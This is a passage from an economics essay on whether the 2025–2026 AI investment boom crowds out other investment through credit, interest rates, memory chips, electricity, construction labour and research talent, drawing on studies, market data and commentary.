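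Bank lending is a closer parallel to the shift into debt. *Housing Price Booms and Crowding-Out Effects in Bank Lending* (Chakraborty, Goldstein and MacKinlay, 2018) used data from 1988 to 2006 to compare American banks in areas where house prices were rising quickly with banks in areas where prices rose more slowly. Banks in the fast-rising areas made more mortgage loans and fewer business loans, and the companies that borrowed from them invested less. The effect was larger when the company had trouble raising money elsewhere or the bank was short of funds. Weaker demand for loans from companies could have produced some of the same pattern, but the paper's tests pointed to the banks' decisions instead.

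These results show that a boom can reduce lending to unrelated firms. They don't show how much total business investment fell, because a company that lost a loan from one bank may have lost a contract to a competitor that borrowed from another. Comparing banks measures the difference between the two companies but misses anything that affected both.

Spain's housing boom shows how the effect can change over time. Martín, Moral-Benito and Schmitz (2021), in *The Financial Transmission of Housing Booms*, used records of banks, firms and individual loans to compare lending by banks with more and less exposure to housing. In the first years of the boom, the exposed banks met the demand for housing credit by lending less to firms outside housing. Later the same banks lent more to those firms than other banks did.

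Banks can lend only a certain multiple of their own capital, so when housing loans first became attractive, a bank already at its limit had to cut other lending to make them. As the boom went on, profits on housing loans added to the bank's capital, which raised the limit and let it lend more to all borrowers. The paper's economic model implies that the crowding out was substantial but had disappeared by the end of the boom.

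The Spanish result supports critics of AI spending for the early years, and AI investment had relied on debt for only about a year at the end of 2026. It also gives proponents some support, because it suggests that the losses to other borrowers could fade if loans for data centres turn out to be profitable. But insurers, asset managers and pension funds hold much of the AI debt, and they do not all expand their lending the way a bank does when its capital grows. The later gains in Spain also depended on rising property values, and the crash that followed wiped out much of the banks' capital.

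A fourth study, *Exporting Liquidity* (Gilje, Loutskina and Strahan, 2016), looks at money moving in the other direction, from a sector with too much of it to places that wanted more. It examines shale discoveries in seven American states between 2003 and 2010. Energy companies paid landowners for the right to drill, and the landowners deposited the money in local banks. Banks with branches in the shale counties then had more to lend, for reasons unrelated to house buyers elsewhere.

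Those banks increased mortgage lending in counties with no shale, but only where they already had branches, and only for mortgages that were hard to resell to investors. National markets were already financing the mortgages that were easy to resell. This pattern suggests that if AI stopped absorbing money, large borrowers with access to national markets might pay slightly less for credit. Small firms might benefit mainly if they already had a relationship with a lender that had money to spare.

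### How quickly each kind of money could move

The hyperscalers can redirect their own cash within a quarter, as Alphabet did when it stopped buying back shares. The later effects are slower and harder to see. Based on the 2026 figures, roughly a third of each extra dollar of capex would otherwise have gone to shareholders, who would probably have saved most of it. Some of those savings would have financed other companies over months or years, mostly through newly issued shares and bonds.

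Debt is the easiest source of funding to redirect in the short term, but mainly between similar borrowers. An insurer that buys Meta's bonds could instead buy a railway's or the government's on the same day. It would be much less likely to lend to a small manufacturer, which depends on a bank. The housing studies suggest that such firms can lose credit for several years before lenders' capital grows enough to meet demand, if it does.

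Venture capital is the hardest funding to redirect within a year or two, because contracts and partners' expertise tie much of it to particular kinds of company. Over a decade it can move as far as the other sources, since pension funds and endowments choose again where to invest each time a venture fund raises money. The argument that AI start-ups took money from climate or biotechnology companies is therefore stronger for the 2030s than for 2026, but even then it needs evidence that the investors would have stayed in venture capital.

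The critics' argument that AI spending displaces other investment is stronger for recent projects than for earlier ones, because funding has shifted from profits to borrowing. A data centre that Microsoft built from spare cash in 2023 mostly displaced payouts to its shareholders. One that a separate company built with borrowed money in 2026 competed with factories and house-builders for loans. An estimate based on the early years of the boom would therefore understate how much other investment the newest projects displace.

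## How much other investment does AI spending displace?

Economists who think AI displaces a lot of other investment usually name interest rates as the main cause. Their reasoning comes from an old argument about government borrowing, which Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, explains in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026). Near full employment, when almost everyone who wants a job has one, households and companies are already using the credit available at the current interest rate. To borrow more, a government has to offer lenders a higher rate, which makes some private projects unprofitable. Krugman argues that a surge in private spending has the same effect and that AI has produced one.

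AI spending can also displace other investment through the Federal Reserve, which may have to keep its interest rate higher to hold down inflation even if AI companies borrow nothing. In August 2025 the economist Neil Dutta described one way this could happen (Fortune, 2025). Investors were bidding up the shares of companies that announced AI spending, which encouraged more spending, and the Fed might respond with tighter policy. A data centre that Microsoft pays for out of its profits can therefore raise mortgage rates.

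In a slump, the same data centre might displace nothing. The builders it employs would otherwise be idle, and with inflation low the central bank has no reason to raise rates. Shops that sell to the builders may expand, an effect called crowding in. Krugman points to the years after 2008, when governments cut spending for fear of crowding out private investment, although unemployment was so high that there was little to crowd out. He thinks the crowding-out argument does apply to the United States in late 2026, because unemployment is relatively low and inflation is elevated.

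Higher interest rates hurt projects that pay back slowly the most. A machine that earns $1 a year for five years is worth $4.33 when the interest rate is 5% and $4.21 when it is 6%, about 3% less. A building that earns $1 a year for 30 years falls from $15.37 to $13.76, about 10% less. AI servers last around six years, so AI companies can push interest rates up with little harm to themselves but much more to developers of houses and offices. Krugman used similar reasoning in *Warning* to argue that the Fed could not rescue the AI boom by cutting rates. Jerome Powell, then Fed chair, said in October 2025 that data-centre spending was not especially sensitive to interest rates, according to Fortune (2025).

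How much other investment AI spending displaces depends partly on how the hyperscalers pay for data centres. In Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026), Chinn adapts a diagram that Steven Fazzari and other economists published in 1988. It shows that a company's cost of funds stays the same until it has used up its cash flow, then rises with each extra dollar. The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres with cash, but they passed that point in 2026, so Chinn expects them to become more sensitive to interest rates. If he is right, other borrowers will bear less of the adjustment when bond yields rise.

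### Comparing data centres with net investment

One comparison critics use comes from Jason Thomas, head of research at the investment firm Carlyle. He wrote in January 2026 that, on current projections, data centres might soon consume "virtually all the economy's net private capital formation". Private investment averages about 18% of American GDP, but most of it builds homes or replaces things that have worn out. Excluding those leaves net investment of 3% of GDP, or roughly $900 billion a year. The blogger mc quotes the passage in *Will data center capex crowd out private investment?*

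His $900 billion is about right. According to *Net domestic investment*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, net investment by American businesses averaged $845 billion in 2025 and ran at an annual rate of $853 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But he compared it with projections of hyperscaler capex, which are worldwide and gross rather than domestic and net.

Excluding spending outside the United States is the larger correction. In August 2026, analysts expected hyperscalers' capex for the year to total $794 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Goldman's economists subtracted what the hyperscalers were already spending in 2022, added private and foreign companies, and used the locations of announced projects to estimate where the money would go. Their totals were about $1 trillion worldwide and $581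 billion in the United States.

Correcting for wear and tear takes some guesswork. Goldman puts total AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. If the United States received the same share of that total as it did of 2026 investment, its stock of AI investment grew from about $465 billion to $1,050 billion during 2026. If 65% of that stock is servers and network equipment, as in Alphabet's recent mix, and lasts six years, while the rest is buildings that last 25 years, as Microsoft now assumes, then about $90 billion of the year's spending would only make up for wear. That would leave net AI investment of around $490 billion.

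| Comparison, $ billion a year | AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' gross worldwide capex, against net US business investment | 794 | 853 | 93% |
| Gross US AI investment, against net US business investment | 581 | 853 | 68% |
| Net US AI investment, against net US business investment | 490 | 853 | 57% |
| Gross US AI investment, against gross US business investment | 581 | 4,050 | 14% |

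The last total comes from FRED's *Gross private domestic investment* and dates from mid-2025, so the 14% is slightly too high. The shares of net investment are probably too high as well, because they compare a full year of AI spending with net investment in the first quarter, before much of the year's growth. Thomas's claim is still right in a weaker form, since AI accounts for roughly half of what American businesses are adding to their stock of buildings, equipment and software.

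Depreciation makes less difference now than it will later, because most of the servers are new. If AI spending levelled off at $581 billion a year, within about six years nearly all server spending would go to replacing old servers, and AI's share of net investment would fall towards zero, although its use of resources would not. Net investment measures how fast the capital stock is growing, but the amount of other activity that AI displaces depends on gross spending.

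Total net investment can also grow, because businesses can save more, as they did in 2025. According to FRED's *Net private saving*, the net saving of American businesses (the profits they keep after tax, dividends and depreciation) rose from an annual rate of $997 billion in the first quarter to $1,336 billion in the fourth. By the fourth quarter, it exceeded their net investment by about $560 billion a year. *Is AI crowding out other investment?*, a Project Syndicate column on the site of PubAffairs Bruxelles, describes demand for capital surging just as savings decline. That doesn't fit American businesses in 2025, though the federal government was borrowing heavily and absorbed much of what others saved.

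Thomas was as worried about risk as about displacement. According to AdvisorAnalyst's *Five Questions for 2026*, a summary of his report, American data-centre development in 2025 exceeded spending on all other commercial buildings combined. Since the release of ChatGPT, the value of data-centre assets had grown 3.2-fold, while other property development had grown by less than 10%. Thomas expected investors to grow nervous about having their shares, property and loans all depend on the success of AI, and he thought this might eventually limit the boom. If he is right, the limit protects other borrowers, because a pension fund that refuses to put more than a fifth of its money into AI has to lend the rest to somebody else.

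### Does the money go where it is worth most?

In a June 2026 New York Times essay, Jennifer Harris, an economic official in the Biden administration, relied on Thomas's warning. She argues, in passages quoted in NextDraft's *The Elephant in the Boom*, that AI is partly causing the weakness in the rest of the economy by taking so much land, talent, material and, above all, money. According to Wendy's forum post *AI starving economy of resources*, Harris's examples include housing, manufacturing, mid-sized businesses and start-ups outside AI.

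*A Quick Refresher on Markets*, from the conservative think tank American Action Forum, replied that capital goes to whoever offers the highest return after allowing for risk. It argued that if housing or energy were a better use of the money, they would offer a higher return, and that if AI used up all the capital in the United States, more would arrive from the rest of the world.

The reply concedes that AI may be making capital more expensive and harder to get, and adds that "there is no right to cheap, easy capital". But if higher borrowing costs lead a manufacturer to drop a factory, AI has crowded out that factory. Harris and the think tank disagree mainly about whether the lost factory matters.

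Bids reflect private returns, so a data centre can outbid a block of flats without having the higher social return. Krugman adds that the tax code subsidises data centres, so the bidders don't compete on equal terms. He also argues that private companies make expensive mistakes, such as the $80 billion that Meta spent on its virtual world, the metaverse.

Harris wants the government and the Fed to support housing, energy infrastructure, new businesses and critical supply chains, for example through discounted loans. Near full employment, these loans would help house-builders outbid other borrowers, including some AI companies, without adding to the supply of builders or savings. Everyone without a discount would pay a little more. This might be worthwhile if housing has the higher social return, but it would change which investments are displaced without reducing the total. Harris also argues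 that shortages in these sectors drive inflation, so investing in them would bring prices down. But new homes and power lines would take years to do that, and building them would add to demand in the meantime.

### Foreign money in the 1990s and now

The think tank's claim about foreign capital is the easiest part of the dispute to check. Krugman finds that business investment in information equipment and software has risen as a share of GDP since the beginning of 2023, while all other investment has fallen. When he repeats the calculation for the 1990s boom, he finds that investment outside technology rose too. Krugman notes in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates* that telecommunications companies did most of the extra spending in that boom.

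Krugman attributes this mostly to heavy foreign investment in the United States in the 1990s. When foreigners lend to Americans, Americans can buy more from abroad than they sell, so they can install more equipment without building fewer houses. He sees no similar surge in the balance of payments this time. The 1990s therefore support the think tank's argument that capital flows in when a boom needs it, but his reading of the current figures counts against it.

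How much other spending AI investment displaces depends heavily on how much it raises net imports (imports minus exports), because every dollar of it has to be matched by extra output, extra net imports or less spending on something else. Suppose that the $581 billion of American AI investment leaves GDP $100 billion, or about 0.3%, higher than it would otherwise be, and that two thirds of the money goes on imported equipment, as with the server racks that Carpinelli and colleagues priced. That equipment would be worth $387 billion.

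If foreigners finance all of those imports, Americans have to cut other spending by $94 billion, or 16 cents per dollar of AI investment. If net imports are no higher than they would have been without the boom, Americans must be buying less of other imports or exporting more, and the cut is $481 billion, or 83 cents per dollar. Part of the cut can fall on consumption and government spending, so neither figure measures lost investment alone. But rising share prices have encouraged consumers to spend more, which leaves more of the cut to fall on other investment and government spending.

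This arithmetic also makes it hard to reconcile the popular claims that AI spending has added a lot to GDP and that it has displaced a lot of other investment. Some people subtract data centres from GDP growth and assume that nothing would have replaced them, a habit that the newsletter Slow Boring criticises. They are in effect assuming that the workers who built the data centres would otherwise have been idle, in which case AI displaced very little. Someone who thinks AI displaced other investment worth most of what it cost has to accept that it added little to GDP. Both effects can be small only if foreigners have financed most of the boom.

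Krugman's evidence on foreign money is not conclusive. He compares the recent inflow with the inflow in earlier years, but the right comparison is with what 2026 would have been without the boom. The tariffs of 2025 may have reduced other imports, so AI could have increased the inflow a lot even if the total stayed flat. Assuming an answer in a model doesn't settle the question either. When Wachter and Wachter calculate how much AI firms invest, they assume that global investors will supply any amount of capital at a given return, so AI cannot crowd out other investment in that part of their model.

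### What else held back other investment?

Investment can grow while its share of GDP falls. Suppose investment outside technology starts at 14% of GDP and grows by 3% a year while GDP grows by 5%. After three and a half years, its share is down to 13.1%, although companies are spending 11% more in cash terms. In the United States, however, the fall in business investment outside the AI-related categories that Chinn showed on Econbrowser remains after adjusting for inflation.

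Other investment may have weakened for several reasons besides AI. Tariffs made imported machinery and steel more expensive and left companies unsure what they would pay the following year. Federal deficits raised borrowing costs through the same mechanism as AI. Factory construction had surged after two 2022 laws subsidized chip and clean-energy plants, and it was likely to fall as companies finished those plants and Congress withdrew some of the support.

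The kinds of investment that weakened provide a partial test of whether interest rates were the main cause. If they were, buildings should have suffered most and short-lived equipment least. Construction of housing, offices and factories did fall while data-centre construction rose, according to a chart Krugman borrows from the financier Steven Rattner. But Pantheon Macroeconomics found in February 2026 that investment in equipment outside AI was also shrinking, a decline that one of its analysts called "worryingly broad-based", as Edwards reported. Krugman had himself written in *Warning* that economists have had a hard time finding any effect of interest rates on business investment. Tariffs explain the weakness in equipment more easily than interest rates do, though AI may have contributed by making chips and electricity more expensive.

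Company accounts also show investment concentrating in a few firms. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, used the tone of earnings calls to measure how positively listed American companies viewed AI. All the growth in capital spending and research budgets came from the largest companies with a positive view of AI. This pattern could arise because AI was taking money from other companies, or because those companies had fewer projects worth funding.

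### Goldman's estimate

In August 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle looked at each way AI could displace other activity, rather than comparing trends, Axios reported. They put AI investment at about $600 billion for the year and found that the surge in AI companies' debt had raised other companies' borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points. That might have reduced investment outside AI by $10 billion, less than 2 cents for each dollar of AI investment.

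The 2 cents covers only one kind of displacement. Rindels and Mericle also found that data centres were drawing workers and equipment away from other building sites, because gross margins on data-centre construction were more than twice those on projects outside technology. They also expected companies to pay for AI services partly by cutting other software and technology budgets, which has little effect on GDP because it moves spending from one supplier to another. Axios gives no dollar figure for either effect, and the $10 billion excludes projects, such as a hospital wing, that are never built because the contractor took a data-centre job.

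If a 0.05-point rise in interest rates reduces other investment by $10 billion, as estimated, a full point would reduce it by $200 billion, or about 5% of business investment outside AI. If this ratio holds for larger increases, the amount AI displaces depends on how much of the rise in borrowing costs is due to AI.

| Rise in borrowing costs due to AI | Other business investment lost | Lost per dollar of AI investment |
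|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points (Goldman's estimate) | $10 billion | 2 cents |
| 0.25 points | $50 billion | 8 cents |
| 0.5 points | $100 billion | 17 cents |
| 1 point | $200 billion | 33 cents |

The half-point row matches a result from Wachter and Wachter, whose model can also calculate how the prospect of an AI boom changes interest rates. With their preferred settings, the rate on safe assets rises by about half a point. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher rate. This effect does not depend on the supply of bonds.

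Goldman and Krugman disagree largely because they measure different things. Goldman's 0.05 points is the effect of AI companies' debt sales on other companies' borrowing costs. Krugman is talking about the whole rise in long-term rates, which includes the Fed's response to higher demand and also makes mortgages more expensive. His evidence will tend to overstate AI's effect because it is a correlation over time and does not separate AI from other causes of weak investment. Goldman's method can miss effects outside the channels its economists chose, so it will tend to understate AI's effect.

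Goldman's note was also written earlier, when the hyperscalers had only recently begun to rely on outside money, and it described the effect as limited so far. By October, when Krugman was writing, long-term rates were soaring. Even so, judging by the table, AI would have to raise rates implausibly far to displace most of its own cost through business borrowing alone. In the invented example at the start, AI stopped breaking even when 54 cents of each dollar came out of other investment. By Goldman's ratio, rates would have to rise about 1.6 points to reach that share, although a smaller rise might be enough once housing and the competition for builders are included.

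### How much of the rise in rates is due to AI?

Bond markets provide some evidence that AI has raised interest rates. In June 2026 a strategist at Barclays told BNN Bloomberg (2026) that real yields, which are bond yields adjusted for expected inflation, had risen while inflation expectations had stayed fairly steady. An investment boom would have that effect because it raises demand for capital. But according to the same report, Fed policy, inflation data, government deficits and global demand for safe assets still mattered more. A Reuters column in May attributed some of the turmoil in bond markets to the oil shock from the war with Iran, but suggested that the scale of AI capital spending was perhaps a bigger influence.

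In an August column on interest.co.nz, the economist Nouriel Roubini called AI capital spending a major driver of bond yields since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He noted that American yields had climbed from 1% during the pandemic to around 5% or more. Most of that climb came before ChatGPT's release, while the Fed was raising rates to fight inflation.

Krugman's view changed during the year. In a May post that the Italian site Astrid republished, he attributed the rise in rates to inflation. He noted that the yield on ten-year government bonds was only about as high as when Donald Trump took office and below its 2023 peak. By October he considered the AI boom the main cause of soaring long-term rates. Both views could have been right when he wrote them, since the hyperscalers borrowed more as the year went on. Hyperscaler capex had more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, yet the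 ten-year yield did not rise above its 2023 level, so any effect of AI on rates before 2026 was small enough for other forces to mask.

The investment manager PIMCO looked at how markets reacted to major AI model releases since 2023. Long-term yields, both nominal and inflation-adjusted, tended to fall around the releases. If investors thought that better AI meant scarcer capital, yields should have risen. The result counts against the idea that optimism about AI pushes rates up, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of borrowing. Bond sales, such as Meta's, add to the supply of debt on different days from model releases, and a good model may lead investors to expect lower inflation or fewer jobs, either of which could lower yields.

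Other borrowers did not obviously run short of credit before 2026. Worldwide bond sales by nonfinancial companies grew from about $2.1 trillion in 2023 to $3 trillion in 2025, according to the BIS bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues. AI firms' sales rose from $79 billion to $243 billion over the same period, so sales by all other companies grew by over a third. Some of those bonds only replaced old debt, so the increase does not prove that investment grew, but it makes a general shortage of credit in 2025 unlikely.

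The 2026 figures are harder to dismiss. The advisory firm Chatham Financial expects AI capex of over $830 billion for the year, about half the previous year's volume in the investment-grade American corporate bond market, according to Global Finance's *AI*. That comparison exaggerates how much the hyperscalers need from bond buyers, because they can still cover most of their capex from operating cash flow. The magazine found credit markets resilient so far.

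Aldasoro and colleagues also compared countries, using an index of how well prepared each was for AI in 2023. Since the end of that year, business investment has grown faster in countries with high scores than in those with low ones. Total investment was also higher relative to GDP in the high-scoring countries, from which the BIS economists infer that business investment did not grow at the expense of housing or public projects. This is weak evidence about displacement because the comparison of total investment, which covers 32 economies, looks at levels and can't show whether housing or public investment fell as AI spending rose. High-scoring countries also tend to be richer and to differ in many other ways. The comparison stops at the end of 2025, just as the hyperscalers were turning to the bond market.

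## Which materials and people does the boom take from other uses?

Workers and materials can be a tighter limit than credit, because a foreign saver can buy Meta's bonds in a day, but it takes years to build a memory-chip factory or train an electrician. If the supply of something is fixed for now and AI companies use more of it, everyone else gets less, whatever the interest rate.

How much other buyers lose depends on how they and manufacturers respond to the price. Suppose a $1 rise in the price of a part leads other buyers to give up d parts and manufacturers to produce s more. When AI companies order one extra part, the price rises until the two responses add up to one part, so other buyers lose d/(d + s) of a part. This fraction is the displacement share. While the factories are full, s is zero and other buyers lose the whole part. If s grows to equal d, they lose half, and if it reaches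 nine times d, they lose a tenth. Because s usually grows over time, the displacement share usually shrinks, at a speed that differs between resources.

The price rise is mostly a transfer from buyers to suppliers, but society loses when a carmaker builds fewer cars because of it, or when someone uses extra labour and materials to get round the shortage.

### Memory chips

Computers, phones and cars all need DRAM, the memory that holds the data a device is working on. AI servers use large amounts of it, partly as stacks of chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). DRAM sales reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026). 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) reports that shipments, measured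 in bits, grew only about 4% from the previous quarter.

By those figures, sales a year earlier were about $43 billion. Even if shipments grew by 20% over the year, the quarter's chips would have cost about $51 billion at the old prices. Almost $150 billion of the quarter's sales would then come from higher prices, though some of that reflects a shift towards more expensive kinds of chip. Much of the money became profit. SK Hynix, a South Korean manufacturer, had an operating margin of 80% in the quarter, according to Hsiao's *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (2026). Micron, its American rival, had a margin of 80.7% in its latest quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Micron, SK hynix Report Record Results as AI Memory Supply Remains Constrained* (2026). The higher prices are a transfer for the world as a whole, but a real cost to a country that imports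 its memory.

Smartphone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026, the steepest drop on record, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), from the market-research firm IDC. In its December forecast, summarised in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026), IDC names demand from AI data centres as the main cause. The 2025 and 2026 prices and revenues below are calculated backwards from the forecast's growth rates.

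| Smartphones | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments, millions | 1,267 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Of which under $200, millions | 533 | 285 | 180 |
| Average price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Revenue, $ billion | 576 | 638 | 650 |

Revenue rises by 13% over two years while the number of phones falls by a quarter. Phones under $200 account for more than the whole drop. Shipments of phones above $200 grow slightly, partly because some models that used to cost less have risen above that price. Counterpoint expects shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026), while IDC expects a fall of 12.6%. The difference is about 70 million phones.

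Prices give a rough idea of what a lost phone was worth. With 20% growth in shipments, a gigabit of DRAM would have cost about 50 cents a year earlier, compared with $1.90 now. Phone makers who stopped buying at some price in between valued the gigabit at that price. If those prices were spread evenly over the range, the gigabits that moved from phones to data centres were worth $1.20 each in the phones, on average. An AI company that pays $1.90 for one therefore causes a real loss of $1.20, and the other 70 cents is a transfer to the manufacturer. On every gigabit that phone makers still buy, the whole increase of $1.40 is a transfer. This method probably understates the harm, because someone who can afford only a $150 phone may value it far more than she can pay.

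According to TechRadar, OpenAI head Sam Altman called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM is in personal computers, though he later said people had taken the remark out of context. The best argument for his view is that a laptop's memory, unlike a server's, is idle for most of the day, though the owner bought the laptop for the hours when she uses it.

Higher memory prices have so far cut carmakers' profits more than their output. They have added about €2 billion to costs at Bosch, the German car-parts maker, according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* (2026). Bosch expects memory, circuit boards and capacitors together to add 2,000 to 3,000 yuan to the cost of a basic petrol car in 2027, and 20,000 to 25,000 yuan (around $3,000) to a car with the most advanced driver assistance and dashboard, as 张 (2026) reports in *存储芯片涨价冲击汽车业，车企如何破局*.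 Chinese carmakers can pass on almost none of these costs because sales and prices are falling. AI is not the only cause of the higher costs. The average car held 278 gigabytes of memory chips in 2026, up from 90 in 2023, and manufacturers are closing the older production lines that many cars depend on.

New supply will take at least two years. Counterpoint expects the main new factories to open only in 2028 (凤凰网, 2026, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*). Samsung, the largest producer, plans to invest much more in 2027 but told analysts that this could hardly raise output in 2028, because factories take so long to build and bring into production (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*). SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its managers also warned that more factories would not increase supply proportionally,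 because a growing share of output is HBM and other advanced products, which need more resources to produce (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

These companies gain when customers believe the shortage will last, because those customers sign long contracts at high prices. The memory market has also had many gluts. But IDC, which sells forecasts rather than chips, also expects the shortage to last until at least the second half of 2028. So for 2026 and 2027, s is small and other buyers bear most of the loss. By 2030 they may bear much less, unless AI demand grows as fast as factory capacity.

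### Electricity and grid equipment

Data centres in Virginia used about 24 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, over a quarter of the state's supply. By the conversion Wells gives, that is enough for 2.2 million homes. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres worldwide to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, about double the 2025 figure (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

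Households cannot easily cut back on electricity, so a higher price mostly transfers income from them to power producers. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, pays power stations to commit to being available in a future year. The price it paid for the year from June 2025 was about $270 per megawatt per day, up from $29 the year before. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, attributed about $9.3 billion of that year's $14.7 billion bill to existing and expected data centres. Most of the money went to power stations that already existed, so it was largely a transfer from customers to the stations' owners.

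Upgrading the grid uses copper, transformers and engineers. Ma (2025) notes in *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect* that some utilities have raised everyone's rates to pay for the upgrades. Households then pay for resources that data centres use, which is a harmful spillover because the companies deciding whether to build do not face that cost.

The boom can also delay other users' grid connections. Utilities usually connect new customers in turn, so a food factory that waits three years behind a data centre loses three years of output, even if it would have paid more for the connection. This loss does not show up in any price, so an estimate of displacement based on electricity prices alone would miss it.

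The grid takes longer to expand than memory production. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that building a transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight years and found that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Its latest outlook still lists connection delays and shortages of power equipment among the limits on data centres. The lines will last for decades, though, and could serve other customers if AI demand fell. The shortage also varies by country. Ma notes that China has more electricity than it needs, so a data centre there may take little power from other users.

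### Builders

According to Ma, Neil Dutta worried that data centres would make it harder to build homes in a country that already has too few. Dutta offered no figures on workers. Ma also points out that high mortgage rates had already led house-builders to cut back, so some of the workers might otherwise have been idle.

A data centre is mostly wiring and cooling, so it needs electricians and pipefitters more than carpenters or roofers. It therefore competes for workers more directly with hospitals, factories and power stations than with houses. Goldman Sachs found that margins on data-centre construction were more than twice those on projects outside technology, which suggests why contractors would choose a data centre over a hospital.

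Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a December 2026 article in Fortune. That figure, about 4% of the roughly eight million Americans who work in construction, measures how many people the boom employs, not how many it took from other sites. To estimate how many it took, an economist could compare wages and vacancies for electricians and roofers in each city. If electricians' pay is rising quickly where data centres are being built and roofers' pay is not, the boom is drawing on workers other projects wanted.

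Higher pay for electricians is again a transfer. The loss is the delay to other projects, such as a new hospital wing. Overtime and travelling crews can add labour within months, but an American electrician's apprenticeship lasts four or five years, so apprentices who started when the boom began in 2023 are only now finishing.

### AI researchers

Researchers are the scarcest of these resources and the hardest to count. Jurowetzki and colleagues used publication records to track AI researchers' moves between universities and companies in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021). They found a growing net flow into companies, especially from elite universities to firms such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

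Jurowetzki and colleagues studied which researchers left academia for industry using a survival regression, which estimates how likely someone is to leave in a given year if they have stayed until then. Researchers who worked on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, were more likely to leave, as were those whose papers had more impact. Jurowetzki and colleagues then compared the change in citations for researchers who moved with the change for those who stayed, an approach called difference-in-differences. Citations to the movers' work rose at first, but the gain shrank as they spent more time in industry. The team read this as a sign that companies were privatising knowledge that would otherwise have been public.

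The comparison assumes that the movers' citations would have followed the same path as the stayers' if they had not moved. But companies may have hired people at the height of their careers, whose citations would have fallen anyway. Citations also measure influence on published research, so a scientist who stops publishing and improves a product used by millions appears less useful. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so they describe the market for researchers before the spending boom.

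A 2025 follow-up by Jurowetzki and other co-authors examined the kind of work researchers did as well as its influence. According to Wells's summary, it found that leading young researchers who moved to companies went on to produce less novel exploratory science. This is better evidence of a real loss than the citation result, because companies have the least reason to pay for exploratory work, since their rivals can use the results too.

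High pay should draw more students into the field, and a doctorate takes around five years, so the first people attracted by the boom would finish from about 2028. But the companies have also hired some of the professors who would have taught them. If enough professors leave, s could stay low for longer than the length of a degree suggests.

### Did language models starve other kinds of AI?

Some AI researchers think the boom has displaced work on better kinds of AI. François Chollet, who designed the ARC test of abstract reasoning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years. He blamed it for ending the open publication of frontier research and for drawing everyone into large language models, which are trained to predict text. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models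 cannot lead to human-level intelligence and that the field should build "world models", which learn how physical things behave, largely from video.

Some evidence suggests that AI research is narrowing. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that the variety of topics in AI papers had stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range than purely academic ones, with more deep learning and less work on other methods, ethics or health. If a few large firms take most of the gains from AI, research may become less diverse and long-run growth may suffer, according to Liberty Street Economics.

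But the 2020 result predates the investment in language models. It also measures shares, and a method's share can fall while the number of people working on it grows. Similarly, AI's share of start-up funding jumped in 2025 while funding for other start-ups held steady.

Language models have since done things that many of their critics did not expect. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, according to *The Decoder*. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, *Understanding AI* reported. The same month the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum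 computers, according to *The Quantum Insider*.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models were a dead end, but nobody can observe what another approach would have achieved with the same people and chips. The results also make it harder to separate the approaches. Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step by fixed logical rules. Lean belongs to the older, rule-based tradition that critics say language models pushed aside. It has become far more valuable because a model can now write millions of lines of it, which is an example of crowding in within AI research.

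Approaches other than language models still get funding. Google DeepMind's hurricane model now makes three-day forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones, AFP reported in November 2026. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, and investors put about $1 billion into it within months. That is a small fraction of what one hyperscaler spends in a quarter, but it suggests that researchers with unfashionable ideas now compete with the language-model companies mainly for chips and staff, and the boom has made both much more expensive.

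## How do economists estimate what AI investment is worth?

Displacement shares measure how much other activity AI spending crowds out. To judge whether the spending is worthwhile, economists also need b_A, the social value of a dollar of AI investment. They cannot measure it directly, because most of the benefits lie in the future and many never pass through a market. They have tried to infer it from what firms spend, from the tasks AI makes cheaper, from models of full automation, and from the payment users would want for giving up the tools.

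### What the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter start from the firms. They assume that companies keep building until the last data centre only just pays for itself, and then ask how productive AI must be for that to be true. The condition is

expected marginal product of capital = required return + depreciation

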